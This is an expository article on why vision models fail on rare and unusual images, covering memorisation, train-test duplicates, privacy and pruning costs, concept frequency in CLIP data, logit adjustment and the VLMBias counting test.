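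Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that needed less computation. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on the random subsets. This found just 38 pictures with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Most of the memorisation had evidently happened in the earlier layers, which had already given odd pictures features similar to those of other pictures in their class. This may partly explain why retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 recovered only some of its lost accuracy on ObjectNet.

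### When a picture has no relative

These results suggest that memorisation is important for classifying rare cases correctly. A network recognises a strangely posed bee partly because it memorised the label of a training photograph showing another bee in a similar pose. Without such a photograph, the network has to rely on what it learned about bees in general.

General knowledge often still helps. The CIFAR-100 networks got 45% of the dependent test pictures right when trained without those pictures' training partners, while random guessing among 100 classes would get 1%. How well general knowledge works also depends on the question. It may be enough to identify a five-legged dog as a dog, but it gives the wrong answer when the question is how many legs the dog has.

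People collecting training data can therefore gain more from one well-chosen photograph than from hundreds of typical ones. While a thousand more photographs of upright chairs would probably do little to help a model recognize a chair on its side, one photograph of an overturned chair might help a lot, though perhaps only with chairs that have fallen over in much the same way.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare features can also help a model handle new combinations of them. If so, a model could recognise an unusual picture without having trained on a similar one, as long as the picture's parts had appeared separately in training. The experiments include a synthetic toy dataset and a version of MNIST in which some digits, such as 9, are rare. Both are much simpler than photographs of cluttered rooms, so the result may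 not carry over to them.

### Test pictures with a twin in the training set

Feldman and Zhang found that the highest influence scores, those above 0.4, almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken together as a set. In these cases, the network had more or less seen the test picture already.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, searched for duplicate pictures in CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, a companion dataset with ten broader classes. They used a network's features to find the closest training picture for each test picture, and one person checked the pairs by eye. Some duplicates were the same shot with different colours or cropping, and others had differences that a person would notice only on a second look. About 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test pictures and 10% of CIFAR-100's had a duplicate, nearly always in the training set.

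A ResNet-110 network got only 2.9% of the duplicated CIFAR-100 test pictures wrong, compared with 26.1% of the full test set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures from the same source, the error rates of six networks rose by an average of 2.73 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 0.41 on CIFAR-10. The networks kept the same ranking on CIFAR-100, and only two swapped places on CIFAR-10.

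*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) applied a stricter standard and counted about 800 near-duplicates in CIFAR-10, or 8% of the test set. Most classifiers got 99 to 100% of these right, yet the effect on the overall score was still small. If a model scores 93% overall and 100% on the duplicates, its accuracy on the remaining pictures is

(93 − 8) / 0.92 ≈ 92.4%,

which is only 0.6 points lower.

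Duplicates therefore have a limited effect on an average score or a ranking, but a larger one on a test of unusual pictures. If a strange-looking test photograph has a duplicate in the training set, the model can seem to handle strange photographs in general when it may only have learned that one. The bursts of frames in Liu and Burghardt's wildlife photographs caused this problem on a large scale.

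Duplicates also weaken Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 result. Part of the fall from 72% to 45% must come from removing training photographs that duplicate test photographs, so the fall would probably be smaller on a test set without duplicates. It probably wouldn't disappear, because over 80% of the influence scores they found were below 0.4, and most pairs in that range came from different sets of photographs.

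### The cost of privacy and compression

If models need memorisation to recognise rare cases, limiting it should reduce accuracy most on those cases. The clearest example of such a limit is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single training example changes the trained model much. This makes it hard to find out whether a particular person's scan or photograph was in the training data.

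The parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee. Adding one picture to the training set can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e to the power of ε, plus a tiny allowance. Without training on its photograph, 15% of models classified the hairless cat correctly. With ε = 1, adding the photograph can raise that to at most 0.15 × 2.718, or about 41%, instead of 95%. The limit doesn't reduce accuracy on the tabby, because models were already 97% accurate on it without its photograph.

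Feldman calculated how limiting memorisation affects a small group of people or things within a larger dataset. He compared two groups with equally varied pictures, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. Capping every memorisation score at 0.5 lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points for the large group and about 3.5 points for the small one.

Experiments have found larger accuracy gaps between groups under private training. The usual method caps how much each example can adjust the model, then adds random noise. Examples from rare groups tend to produce large adjustments, so the cap affects them most. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a gender classifier this way and found much lower accuracy on black faces than on white ones, with a wider gap than in the ordinary model. In an experiment from *Removing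 Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), private training lowered accuracy by about 7 points on the well-represented classes and 68 points on the under-represented class.

The same paper also found that on two census datasets, Adult and Dutch, minority groups did not always lose more. It suggests that the outcome depends on the model, the privacy method and the complexity of each group's data, as well as the group's size. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) defines the long tail by how atypical an example is, rather than by how often its class occurs. Under this definition, an oddly written 3 is at risk even though the dataset contains many 3s.

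Compression can have a similar effect. Engineers often shrink a network to run on a phone or a camera, for instance by deleting many of its connections (pruning). A smaller network has less capacity to memorise individual labels. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that networks of radically different sizes had similar overall accuracy but behaved very differently on a narrow subset of images. Feldman thinks their work confirms his prediction that limiting memorisation reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others.

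The issue is more pressing in medical imaging, where the rare classes may be serious diseases. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) compared four pruning methods on two long-tailed medical datasets, deleting up to 95% of the connections. They recommend judging compressed models on more than overall performance. A hospital that adopts a compressed model should at least compare its accuracy on each rare disease with the original model's.

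### Better results with less memorisation

Two recent studies appear to contradict Feldman, since they improved a model by reducing memorisation. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave each ImageNet training picture an extra label, chosen at random from 100,000. They added a small output layer to predict this label from the network's features. By the end of training, its predictions were right about 70% of the time, so the features must have contained enough detail to identify many of the pictures individually.

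Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever the extra layer succeeded. Test accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%, but the penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet it helped only when the network trained on a large share of the pictures. They argue that a network with plenty of examples benefits from being pushed towards features the examples share. With few examples, the shared features may be accidents, such as a similar background. Duplicates between training and test pictures explain part of the harm on CIFAR-100, but on a long-tailed version of ImageNet the penalised network could no longer recognise the classes with few training pictures, which supports Feldman's view of rare cases.

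It is also doubtful that the penalty removed memorisation from the ImageNet network. When Becker and colleagues applied it to the final layer, memorisation increased in some earlier layers. When they applied it to every layer, memorisation fell throughout the network, but the gain in test accuracy disappeared.

Their more serious objection is to Feldman's score. On CIFAR-100 it had almost no correlation with their own measure (0.08, where 1 would be perfect agreement). They argue that it measures how unlike the rest of the dataset a picture is, since two similar pictures can both get low scores even if the network has memorised both. This is a fair criticism of the score's name, but it matters less for unusual images. Users need to know whether the other training pictures are enough for the network to get this one right, and Feldman's score measures that.

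In the other study, *Captured by Captions*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) measured how much better a CLIP model matched a picture to its caption when that pair was in the training data. They shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 pictures they studied. On this measure of memorisation, the shuffled pairs averaged 0.586 and the others 0.440.

Wang and colleagues next removed the most memorised pairs from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and retrained the model. They tested its image features by training a new classification layer on them for ImageNet. Removing up to 100 pairs raised accuracy sharply. Removing more lowered it, and between 400 and 800 pairs, accuracy fell below the level reached by removing random pairs. On a sample of 75,000 pairs from another dataset, CC3M, accuracy fell below that level between 1,600 and 3,200 removed pairs.

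In their interpretation, bad captions have the highest scores, followed by atypical but useful pictures. If so, errors can be partly separated from rare examples in practice. This need not conflict with Feldman's argument, which concerns one-off pictures. A wrong caption on an ordinary photograph of a bus is easier to detect, because many other bus photographs have correct captions. But a filter that removes every strongly memorised picture will also remove the rare ones that the model needs.

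COCO and the CC3M sample are far smaller than the datasets used to train the best-known CLIP models. Wang and colleagues found that the same kinds of pairs ranked as most memorised when they trained on a larger collection, YFCC100M, without repeating any picture, so memorisation does not require seeing a photograph many times. A much larger dataset should contain similar pictures for more of the rare ones, but it also brings in new kinds of rare picture. Feldman and Zhang's method would take an enormous amount of computation at that scale, because it requires thousands of complete training runs.

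## Concepts that seldom appear in web-scale training data

Counting pictures takes far less computation than retraining models without them. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often thousands of concepts occur in five collections of captioned web images, then compared the counts with the performance of 10 versions of CLIP and 24 models that generate pictures from text. The largest collection, LAION-400M, has about 400 million captioned images.

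CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with the name of each possible class and picking the closest match. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because the model was not trained on the test's own labelled pictures. The term can suggest that CLIP recognises things that were absent from its training data, and Udandarao and colleagues wanted to check whether this was true.

### How to count a concept in 400 million images

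The team took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. Some were class names, such as "goldfish", and others were nouns from captions.

For the captions, software reduced each word to its dictionary form, so that "dogs" counted as "dog", and listed the captions containing each word. If a name had several words, the software counted only captions that contained all of them. This method is quick but crude, because a caption about a letter lying next to a can opener would count towards "letter opener".

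A tagging model called RAM++ estimated the probability that each concept was present in an image, using a short description of the concept written by GPT-4. The team accepted a tag only if its probability was above 0.7, because they preferred missing some pictures of a concept to counting pictures without it.

The final count included only images where both the caption and the picture matched the concept, because web captions are often about something else. The caption and picture had no concept in common for 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% in YFCC-15M, a collection from the photo site Flickr. A manual check of 200 pairs from each dataset gave similar figures of 7% and 40.5%.

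This method may miss rare things most often, because RAM++ is itself a recognition model. The final count for the red-necked grebe, a water bird, was zero, although 400 million web images very likely include a few.

### Ten times the images for each step up

Across the CLIP models, accuracy rose by roughly equal steps each time the count was multiplied by ten. Udandarao and colleagues call this a log-linear relation:

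accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of images)

Here b is the gain in accuracy from a tenfold increase in training images. Suppose b is ten percentage points, and a model recognises a concept 30% of the time after training on 100 images. It would need 1,000 images to reach 40%, 10,000 to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%. The gain from 30% to 40% would therefore require 900 extra images, compared with 90,000 for the gain from 50% to 60%. Adding 900 images to a concept that already has 100,000 would raise accuracy by only 0.04 points.

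The measured gains were about this size. The table gives the average accuracy (%) of one vision transformer design, ViT-B-16, trained on four of the collections, with concepts grouped by how often they appear in each collection.

| Training data | No images counted | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
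| YFCC-15M | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

From the second column to the last, each tenfold increase in images adds about 6 to 10 points. The differences between collections are larger. On concepts with 1 to 10 images, the network scored 12% after training on CC-3M and 52% after training on LAION-400M. That 52% is higher than the network's score on concepts with over 1,000 images after training on CC-3M.

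Undercounting may explain part of this, because a tagger that misses most pictures of a bird will miss more of them in a bigger collection, and the groups also contain different concepts. Still, a network trained on many varied pictures seems to need far fewer pictures of any one concept. The claim in the paper's subtitle that concept frequency "determines" performance is therefore too strong.

The first column raises a similar doubt about Udandarao and colleagues' claim that models do significantly worse on concepts with a count of zero. Results for the three smaller collections clearly support the claim. For LAION-400M, however, the first two columns are nearly equal, and two other networks trained on it scored slightly higher on zero-count concepts than on those with 1 to 10 images.

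Accuracy also dipped slightly for some very common concepts in CC-3M and CC-12M. Many of these were words with several meanings, such as "watch" and "bear", or broad words such as "dog". The count for "watch" includes people watching something, so it overstates how many wristwatches the model trained on.

### Two controls

Common concepts are also more likely to have near-duplicates of test pictures in the training data. To control for this, Udandarao and colleagues started with a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, which has 200 million images. They removed the 50 million most similar to ImageNet's test pictures and used a CLIP model trained on the other 150 million. Accuracy was substantially lower, but it still increased with the logarithm of the number of times a concept appeared in the training data. The control is probably weaker for the other test sets, because the filter didn't compare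 images with them.

Web collections also tend to have the same common and rare concepts. The correlation between concept counts in any two of the four collections ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. The second control therefore used 30 million artificial images with artificial captions, which had a different mix of concepts, and the relation appeared there too.

The artificial data make it less likely that the result is peculiar to web data. But they do not fully separate rarity from difficulty, because the program that generated the images may have drawn some concepts badly. The image generators in the main study often failed on rare concepts, sometimes drawing the wrong thing.

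### A test made of rare concepts

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They collected 130,000 photographs from Flickr and two search engines and checked the labels by hand. They used only images dated after January 2023 to reduce overlap with the models' training data.

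The published counts for these concepts do not quite agree. The median is 97.5 images, so half of the concepts should have fewer than 98, but the paper also reports that about half have fewer than 1,000. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026), which still uses the test to evaluate a way of choosing training data, repeats the second figure. The concepts are rare in a collection of 400 million by either figure.

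All 40 CLIP models tested scored lower on the rare concepts than on ImageNet, by 11.5 to 36.8 points. One of OpenAI's CLIP models scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on the rare concepts. Two models tied at 83.44% on ImageNet, but one scored 71.9% on the rare concepts and the other 67.3%. Someone choosing between them by ImageNet score would have had no reason to prefer the one that did better on rare concepts, which is a small example of showcase bias.

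Larger models did better on rare concepts even when the training data stayed the same. Of the models trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion images, the smallest scored 41.8% on "Let It Wag!" and the largest, with about 17 times as many parameters, scored 63.5%. Each concept's frequency was the same for both models, so it cannot explain the 22-point difference.

The comparison with ImageNet also mixes the effect of rarity with the difficulty of telling similar things apart. "Let It Wag!" includes aircraft such as the A310 and the DHC-8-300, and small birds such as Cassin's finch and the Kentucky warbler. Most people could not name these either, so many of the photographs are not unusual instances in the sense used here. A ladle or a glass of eggnog is a better example, and a separate score for such everyday things would be more useful than the average over all 290 concepts.

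### Is rarity the cause?

Common words often name things that are easy to learn anyway. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example of "black", which occurs in 3.2% of LAION's captions. Black is directly visible, and black shoes are about the same colour as a black horse. By contrast, the moments "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so a model learns little about one from an example of the other. If a model does better on "black" than on "before", word frequency may be only part of the reason.

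*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* examined 41 CLIP models on ImageNet and found only a weak link between a class's frequency in the training data and the models' accuracy on it. Some errors had little to do with rarity. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and more training images will not make that distinction clear. Models trained on at least 400 million images mostly confused a difficult class with its closest neighbours, while models trained on 12 to 15 million could hardly tell it from most other classes.

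The two studies can be reconciled because Udandarao and colleagues averaged accuracy over groups of concepts with similar counts, and over 17 classification datasets. Averaging smooths out differences between individual concepts, so average accuracy can rise clearly with frequency even if the link is weak for single classes. The ImageNet study also found lower average accuracy on rare classes, though individual classes varied widely around that average. It found a closer link between accuracy and frequency on specialised datasets of birds, flowers and satellite images. A concept's count is therefore much more useful for predicting a model's average accuracy on many rare concepts than its accuracy on any one of them.

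A better test of cause and effect is to change the number of pictures and retrain. The ImageNet study did something close to this with about 450,000 captioned pictures, cutting some classes to a single picture or to none. A CLIP model trained from scratch failed on those classes. A new model that used the text half of an existing CLIP model, kept fixed during training, did much better on them, even on those with no pictures. So scarcity can cause failure, but knowledge from elsewhere can make up for it. However, the existing model had learned from a huge collection that probably included pictures of the missing classes.

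### Why captions help with rare classes

During training, an ordinary classifier scores each picture against every class. Each picture of a common class therefore also trains the network to give rare classes lower scores, and rare classes have few pictures of their own to raise those scores.

CLIP compares a picture only with the captions in the same training batch. In the ImageNet study's data, a batch of 1,024 pictures included about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so when a rare class appeared, many competing common classes were missing. Training an ordinary classifier with a random selection of the class names at each step reduced its preference for common classes to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple captions. A selection of around 100 names worked best.

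Captions that described more of the picture helped further, as did larger collections. Captions also mention thousands of things outside ImageNet's list of classes, and learning about those can help a model recognize the classes on the list.

Vision-language models, which generate their answers as text, may not do equally well. The same study cites work in which such models still struggle with rare concepts, and suggests that they may be more sensitive than CLIP to how often a concept appears in training data.

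### Newer models and unusual combinations

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports that suggestion. In *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026) report that vision-language models still have trouble reasoning about rare objects, which they attribute to the shortage of such objects in the training data. Their add-on, which refines the model's image features and adds hints to the text prompt, improved accuracy on two benchmarks without retraining the model itself. The add-on brings in knowledge from other vision models, so the improvement does not mean the original model already had the knowledge it needed.

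Other researchers have moved from single concepts to pairs. A dog and a piano may each be common in a collection while a dog at a piano is rare. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures this with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(A, B) = log [ P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) ]

Suppose dogs appear in 1 image in 100 and pianos in 1 in 1,000. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 1 image in 100,000. If they appear together in only 1 in a million, the ratio of actual to expected frequency is 0.1 and the PMI is negative. PMI separates the rarity of the pair from the rarity of its parts. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* finds that accuracy rises with PMI, both in CLIP and in larger models that use CLIP to process images. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts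 Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) makes a similar claim about new combinations.

Odd combinations of familiar objects are closer to the problem of unusual instances than rare concepts such as eggnog are. However, some combinations are easy for models even when captions seldom mention them. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana" because they expect bananas to be yellow, but models still do well on yellow bananas because they can combine what they know about yellow things and about bananas.

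It is unclear how strongly a concept's frequency in the training data affects the newest commercial models. Their developers generally keep that data private, so outside researchers cannot count how often each concept appears.

### Logit adjustment

If a model misses rare classes partly because it expects common ones, its scores can be corrected after training. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, describe the standard method. A logit is a label's score before softmax. The correction is

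adjusted score = score − τ × ln(class frequency)

where class frequency is the class's share of the training pictures and τ (tau) sets the strength of the correction.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the class's frequency (the prior) by how well the image fits the class. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so subtracting the logarithm of the frequency (with τ = 1) leaves only the fit.

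Suppose a common class scores 5.0 and a rare one 2.0, and the common class is 1,000 times as frequent. The correction adds the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, to the rare class's score relative to the common one's. The rare class then scores 8.9, higher than the common class's 5.0.

The original three-point lead meant that the model gave the common class about 20 times the probability of the rare class. Based on class frequency alone, the common class should have been 1,000 times as likely. The evidence in the image must therefore have favoured the rare class by about 50 to 1.

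Menon and colleagues tested the correction on four datasets with many rare classes. They measured balanced error, the average of the error rates for each class, so a class with five pictures counts as much as one with 5,000. The table gives these errors in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Correction, τ = 1 | Correction, best τ | Correction during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | 27.2 | 22.6 | 19.1 | 22.3 |
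| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 61.6 | 58.2 | 57.9 | 56.1 |
| ImageNet, long-tailed | 53.1 | 49.7 | 49.6 | 48.9 |
| iNaturalist | 38.7 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 33.6 |

The method in the last column builds the same offset into the loss. The older remedy, multiplying the loss on rare classes by a larger weight, does little once a network fits its training data perfectly, because a loss of zero stays zero at any weight. This may be one reason special losses added only a few points on Liu and Burghardt's wildlife photographs.

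The correction reduced the error on every dataset, mainly on the rare classes, but most of the error remained. On the long-tailed ImageNet, it removed about 3.5 of 53 points of error. Choosing the likely answer evidently causes some of the error there, but only a fairly small share.

It could be larger than the table suggests, because a class's share of the training pictures is an imperfect measure of the model's bias toward that class (its prior). *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead estimates the prior from the model's predictions. This raised the accuracy of methods that already compensated for rare classes by a further 0.2 to 1.7 points, so better estimates seem to help only a little.

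### What the correction costs

The correction treats every class as equally important. In the example above, suppose the pictures the model is used on have the same 1,000 to 1 imbalance as the training data. If the model's probabilities are right, the common class is the correct answer for about 95% of pictures with those two scores. The corrected model labels all of these pictures as the rare class, so it is wrong about 95% of the time. That may be worthwhile if missing the rare class is dangerous, but not for someone sorting holiday photographs.

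The parameter τ controls the trade-off between balanced error and ordinary error (*Long-Tail Temporal Action Segmentation with Group-wise Temporal Logit Adjustment*, 2024). In the example, the rare class scores highest only if τ is above about 0.43.

Improving accuracy on rare classes can sharply reduce accuracy on common ones. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) combined logit adjustment with resampling, which shows the network rare classes more often during training. On a long-tailed CIFAR-100, logit adjustment alone gave 62.4% accuracy on the common classes and 26.1% on the rarest group. Adding resampling, which in effect corrected for the same imbalance a second time, raised accuracy on the rarest group to 31.4% but lowered it to 48.7% on the common classes. Overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%.

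*Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022), an entry in a snake identification competition, was a more natural use. The most common species had 6,472 images and the rarest had five, which at τ = 1 gives the rarest an advantage of about 7.2. The competition's score weighted every species equally, so the entrants had good reason to accept more errors on the common snakes. But the advantage adds no information about how the rare snake looks from angles that its five images don't show.

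### The chair on its side

Logit adjustment changes a label's score by the same amount for every picture. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains that it removes the part of the score that comes from class frequency and keeps the part that depends on how well the picture fits the class. An overturned chair gets a low score because of poor fit, since it looks unlike the chairs in the training data.

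The correction can even make this problem worse. Suppose a network gives an overturned chair a score of 4.0 for "chair" and 3.0 for "sledge", and the training data had 100 times as many chairs as sledges. Without the correction, the network classifies the chair correctly. The correction adds 4.6 to the score for "sledge" relative to "chair", so the network classifies it as a sledge.

*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) states that the method assumes the pictures within each class vary in the same way in training and in use. ObjectNet's photographs violate this assumption by design. In principle, someone could make "chair on its side" a separate class and correct for its frequency, but that would require labelling the training chairs by position and by every other way a chair can be unusual. If the training data had no overturned chairs at all, the formula would require the logarithm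 of zero, which is undefined.

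## Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

The difficulty with a five-legged dog is counting its legs, not naming the animal, so correcting for class frequency does not help. *Vision Language Models are Biased* introduced VLMBias, a test made mostly of familiar things with one part too many or too few, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. Five leading vision-language models of early 2025 answered 17.05% of its questions correctly on average. All five scored 100% on unaltered pictures of the same subjects.

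### How the researchers made the pictures

OpenAI's model o4-mini listed 100 well-known animal species. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The researchers checked the results by hand and kept one picture per animal in which the extra leg was clear. That left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. People who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time, so these pictures qualify as unusual instances.

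The researchers also used image generators to alter the badges of three car brands and the logos of two shoe brands. The generators had a similar weakness, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five.

The researchers generated the other five sets with code, so the counts are exact. They added or removed one star or stripe on 20 national flags, and one row or column on boards for chess, Go, Sudoku and xiangqi (Chinese chess). They removed or replaced one piece in the starting positions of chess and xiangqi. They also changed six classic optical illusions so that the well-known answer became wrong. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them, and in the altered version they really are unequal. The last set contains grids they invented.

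The test's 1,392 images consist of 464 different pictures, each at three sizes. Accuracy was 15.43% at the smallest size and 18.28% at the largest, so a lack of detail explains little of the failure.

Earlier tests often named the oddity in the question, as in "Does the car have square wheels?" VLMBias uses neutral wording, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", though someone could still take that as a question about the species. "Count the legs of this animal" is less ambiguous, but average accuracy was only slightly higher with this type of wording, at 17.65% compared with 16.45% for "How many".

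### Scores before and after the change

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. To confirm that every model recognised the subjects, the researchers first asked two questions about each of 66 unaltered pictures.

The researchers wrote down the canonical answer for each altered picture in advance. For the grids, this is the number that would fit the pattern. The bias rate is the share of the models' answers that match the canonical one. The table gives the averages (%) for the five models.

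| What the models had to count or judge | Correct | Canonical answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.12 | 94.14 | 3.74 |
| Parts of logos | 6.13 | 92.99 | 0.88 |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.25 | 88.92 | 1.83 |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 26.25 | 67.92 | 5.83 |
| Rows and columns of boards | 2.26 | 93.45 | 4.29 |
| Altered illusions (yes or no) | 23.74 | 76.26 | 0 |
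| Shapes or marks in a grid cell | 22.44 | 43.45 | 34.11 |

The published averages are 17.05% for accuracy and 75.70% for the bias rate. Both include unaltered illusions, which make up half of the illusion set. The models scored 78% on these. The table leaves them out, which lowers average accuracy to about 13% and raises the bias rate to about 80%.

The leg counts fit the explanation that models choose the likely answer. A model that had miscounted five legs should have answered "six" about as often as "four". Instead, the usual number made up 94% of all answers, and all other wrong numbers together made up less than 4%.

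Accuracy varied widely by model and type of image. GPT-4.1 got 9.52% of the leg counts right, while none of the other four models reached 1%. Accuracy was 17.57% on shoe logos but 0.44% on car badges, perhaps because a badge takes up so little of the picture. The reasoning models scored 27 to 44% on chess pieces, and the other two models scored about 9%.

Repeating the questions helped only a little. The researchers asked o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 every question five times, and about 93% of the answers matched the model's most common answer to that question. At least one of the five answers was right for 26.55% of the questions, compared with an average accuracy of 17.89%. So for most of these pictures, the models gave nearly all the probability to a wrong answer, rather than ranking the right one a close second. Their stated confidence also averaged 91%, which makes it a poor way to catch the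 errors.

### Recall or counting?

Recall alone would produce perfect scores on the unaltered pictures, as it did for the program that always answers "four". Similarly, someone who knows that a Go board has 19 lines each way can give that number without counting. The scores therefore don't show that the models can count and that a remembered fact gets in the way in the altered pictures.

On the illusions, the models were much better at recalling the usual answer than at judging the picture. The researchers first asked for the name of each illusion, the question that goes with it and the usual answer, and all five models got everything right. When the models had to judge the unaltered drawings, they averaged 78%, and Sonnet 3.7 scored only 43%.

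Counting also seems hard for these models when no familiar number interferes. *Vision Language Models are Biased* cites earlier work in which VLMs correctly counted objects in two ordinary image collections only 20 to 48% of the time. In one of the paper's own control experiments, LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, correctly told four plain rectangles from five 65.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

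If a model cannot count the lines on a Go board, 19 is its best guess, so that answer does not show that a stored fact overrode the picture. The researchers accept that the bias rate only partly separates bias from an inability to count. A cleaner test would use things with no usual number, such as fence posts drawn as thin and as close together as the legs. If a model could count the posts but not the legs, familiarity would be the likely cause of the error.

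Miscounts of closely spaced stripes and board lines are therefore weak evidence that models favor the likely answer. Miscounts of legs are better evidence, since there are only five legs and they are fairly easy to tell apart.

### Changing the cues around the object

The researchers next removed or altered the background in every picture. For the animals, they used software to cut out the body and cropped the image to the legs. For the drawn sets, they used code to remove the familiar surroundings or make them look very different. Average accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

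With the familiar setting cropped out, the models gave the usual number much less often, but the rise in accuracy accounts for only about half of that drop. The rest were replaced by other wrong answers, which rose from about 7% to 27%. We would expect this if the models both lean on familiar answers and count badly. Cropping also makes the legs larger in the frame, as it did with the objects in Borji's boxes, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with familiarity.

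Writing the subject's name in the image is a cleaner experiment because it leaves the original picture unchanged. The researchers added a strip at the top with a label such as "Adidas" or "Ebbinghaus illusion". Accuracy fell by 4.49 points to 12.56%, which means the models lost about a quarter of their correct answers. The drop was more than six points for o3 and o4-mini but less than three for GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 3.7. A strip with an unrelated word would have shown how much of the drop came from the name rather than from the presence of any text.

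Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible added 1.87 points. Asking them to double-check added 2.70.

Stronger hints had a larger effect, but it is hard to interpret. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals rose from 9.52% to 25.27% after the researchers showed it one four-legged and one five-legged example with labels. It reached 60.81% when they also described the labels as verified and warned that the test animal had an unusual number of legs. But every altered mammal in the set has five legs, so the model could have answered "five" based on the example and the warning, without counting.

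The same hints cut o4-mini's bias rate on animals from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy reached only 8.30%. Even with a weaker prior, the model could not count reliably, and nearly four in five of its answers were neither the usual number nor the right one.

### Longer reasoning

If a model answers "four" because it has not looked closely, more reasoning might help. The researchers grouped answers from o3, o4-mini and xAI's Grok 4 by the length of the reasoning before them. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy peaked at about 40% and then declined, while the bias rate kept falling. o3 wrote no reasoning for 36% of the questions.

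The researchers attribute the decline to overthinking. That may be right, but the length of the reasoning wasn't fixed, and the models may well have written more on harder questions. The types of question probably differ between the groups too. In a separate run, o4-mini took an average of 2 seconds on illusions and 17 seconds on chess pieces. The longest group also contained only one answer from o3 and 13 from o4-mini. To show that extra reasoning does harm, someone would have to vary its length on the same questions.

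That separate run gave o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming. Accuracy on the largest images rose from 23.18% to 25.08%, but the model used the tools on only about 30% of the questions. Its accuracy kept rising as it spent more time.

### A pattern invented for the test

The grids have 6 to 12 cells on each side. In a seven-by-seven grid, each cell on the edge holds one circle, each cell in the next ring holds two, each cell in the ring after that holds three, and the centre cell holds four. The researchers altered one cell away from the edge. In grids of circles, they removed one circle or replaced it with another shape. In grids of tally marks, they added or removed one mark. A typical question was "How many circles are there in cell C3?", where three would fit the pattern but the correct answer is two.

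The models were right 22.44% of the time and gave the number that fitted the pattern 43.45% of the time. They could not have memorized this number from the web, because the researchers had made up the grids. In the other sets, the expected answer comes from facts about the world, such as how many legs dogs have, but here it has to come from the surrounding cells. So a general tendency to treat one part of a picture as matching the rest seems to be enough to bias models towards the likely answer, even without a stored fact. Models could easily pick up this tendency in training, since it usually leads to the correct answer.

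This result is much less clear than the one for animals, where almost every error was the usual number. The altered cell differs from the pattern by one, so if models always miscounted by one and were equally likely to go too high or too low, half of their wrong answers would match the pattern by chance. The actual share was 56%. Some miscounts were presumably off by more than one, which would lower the share expected by chance, so the pattern probably did influence some answers.

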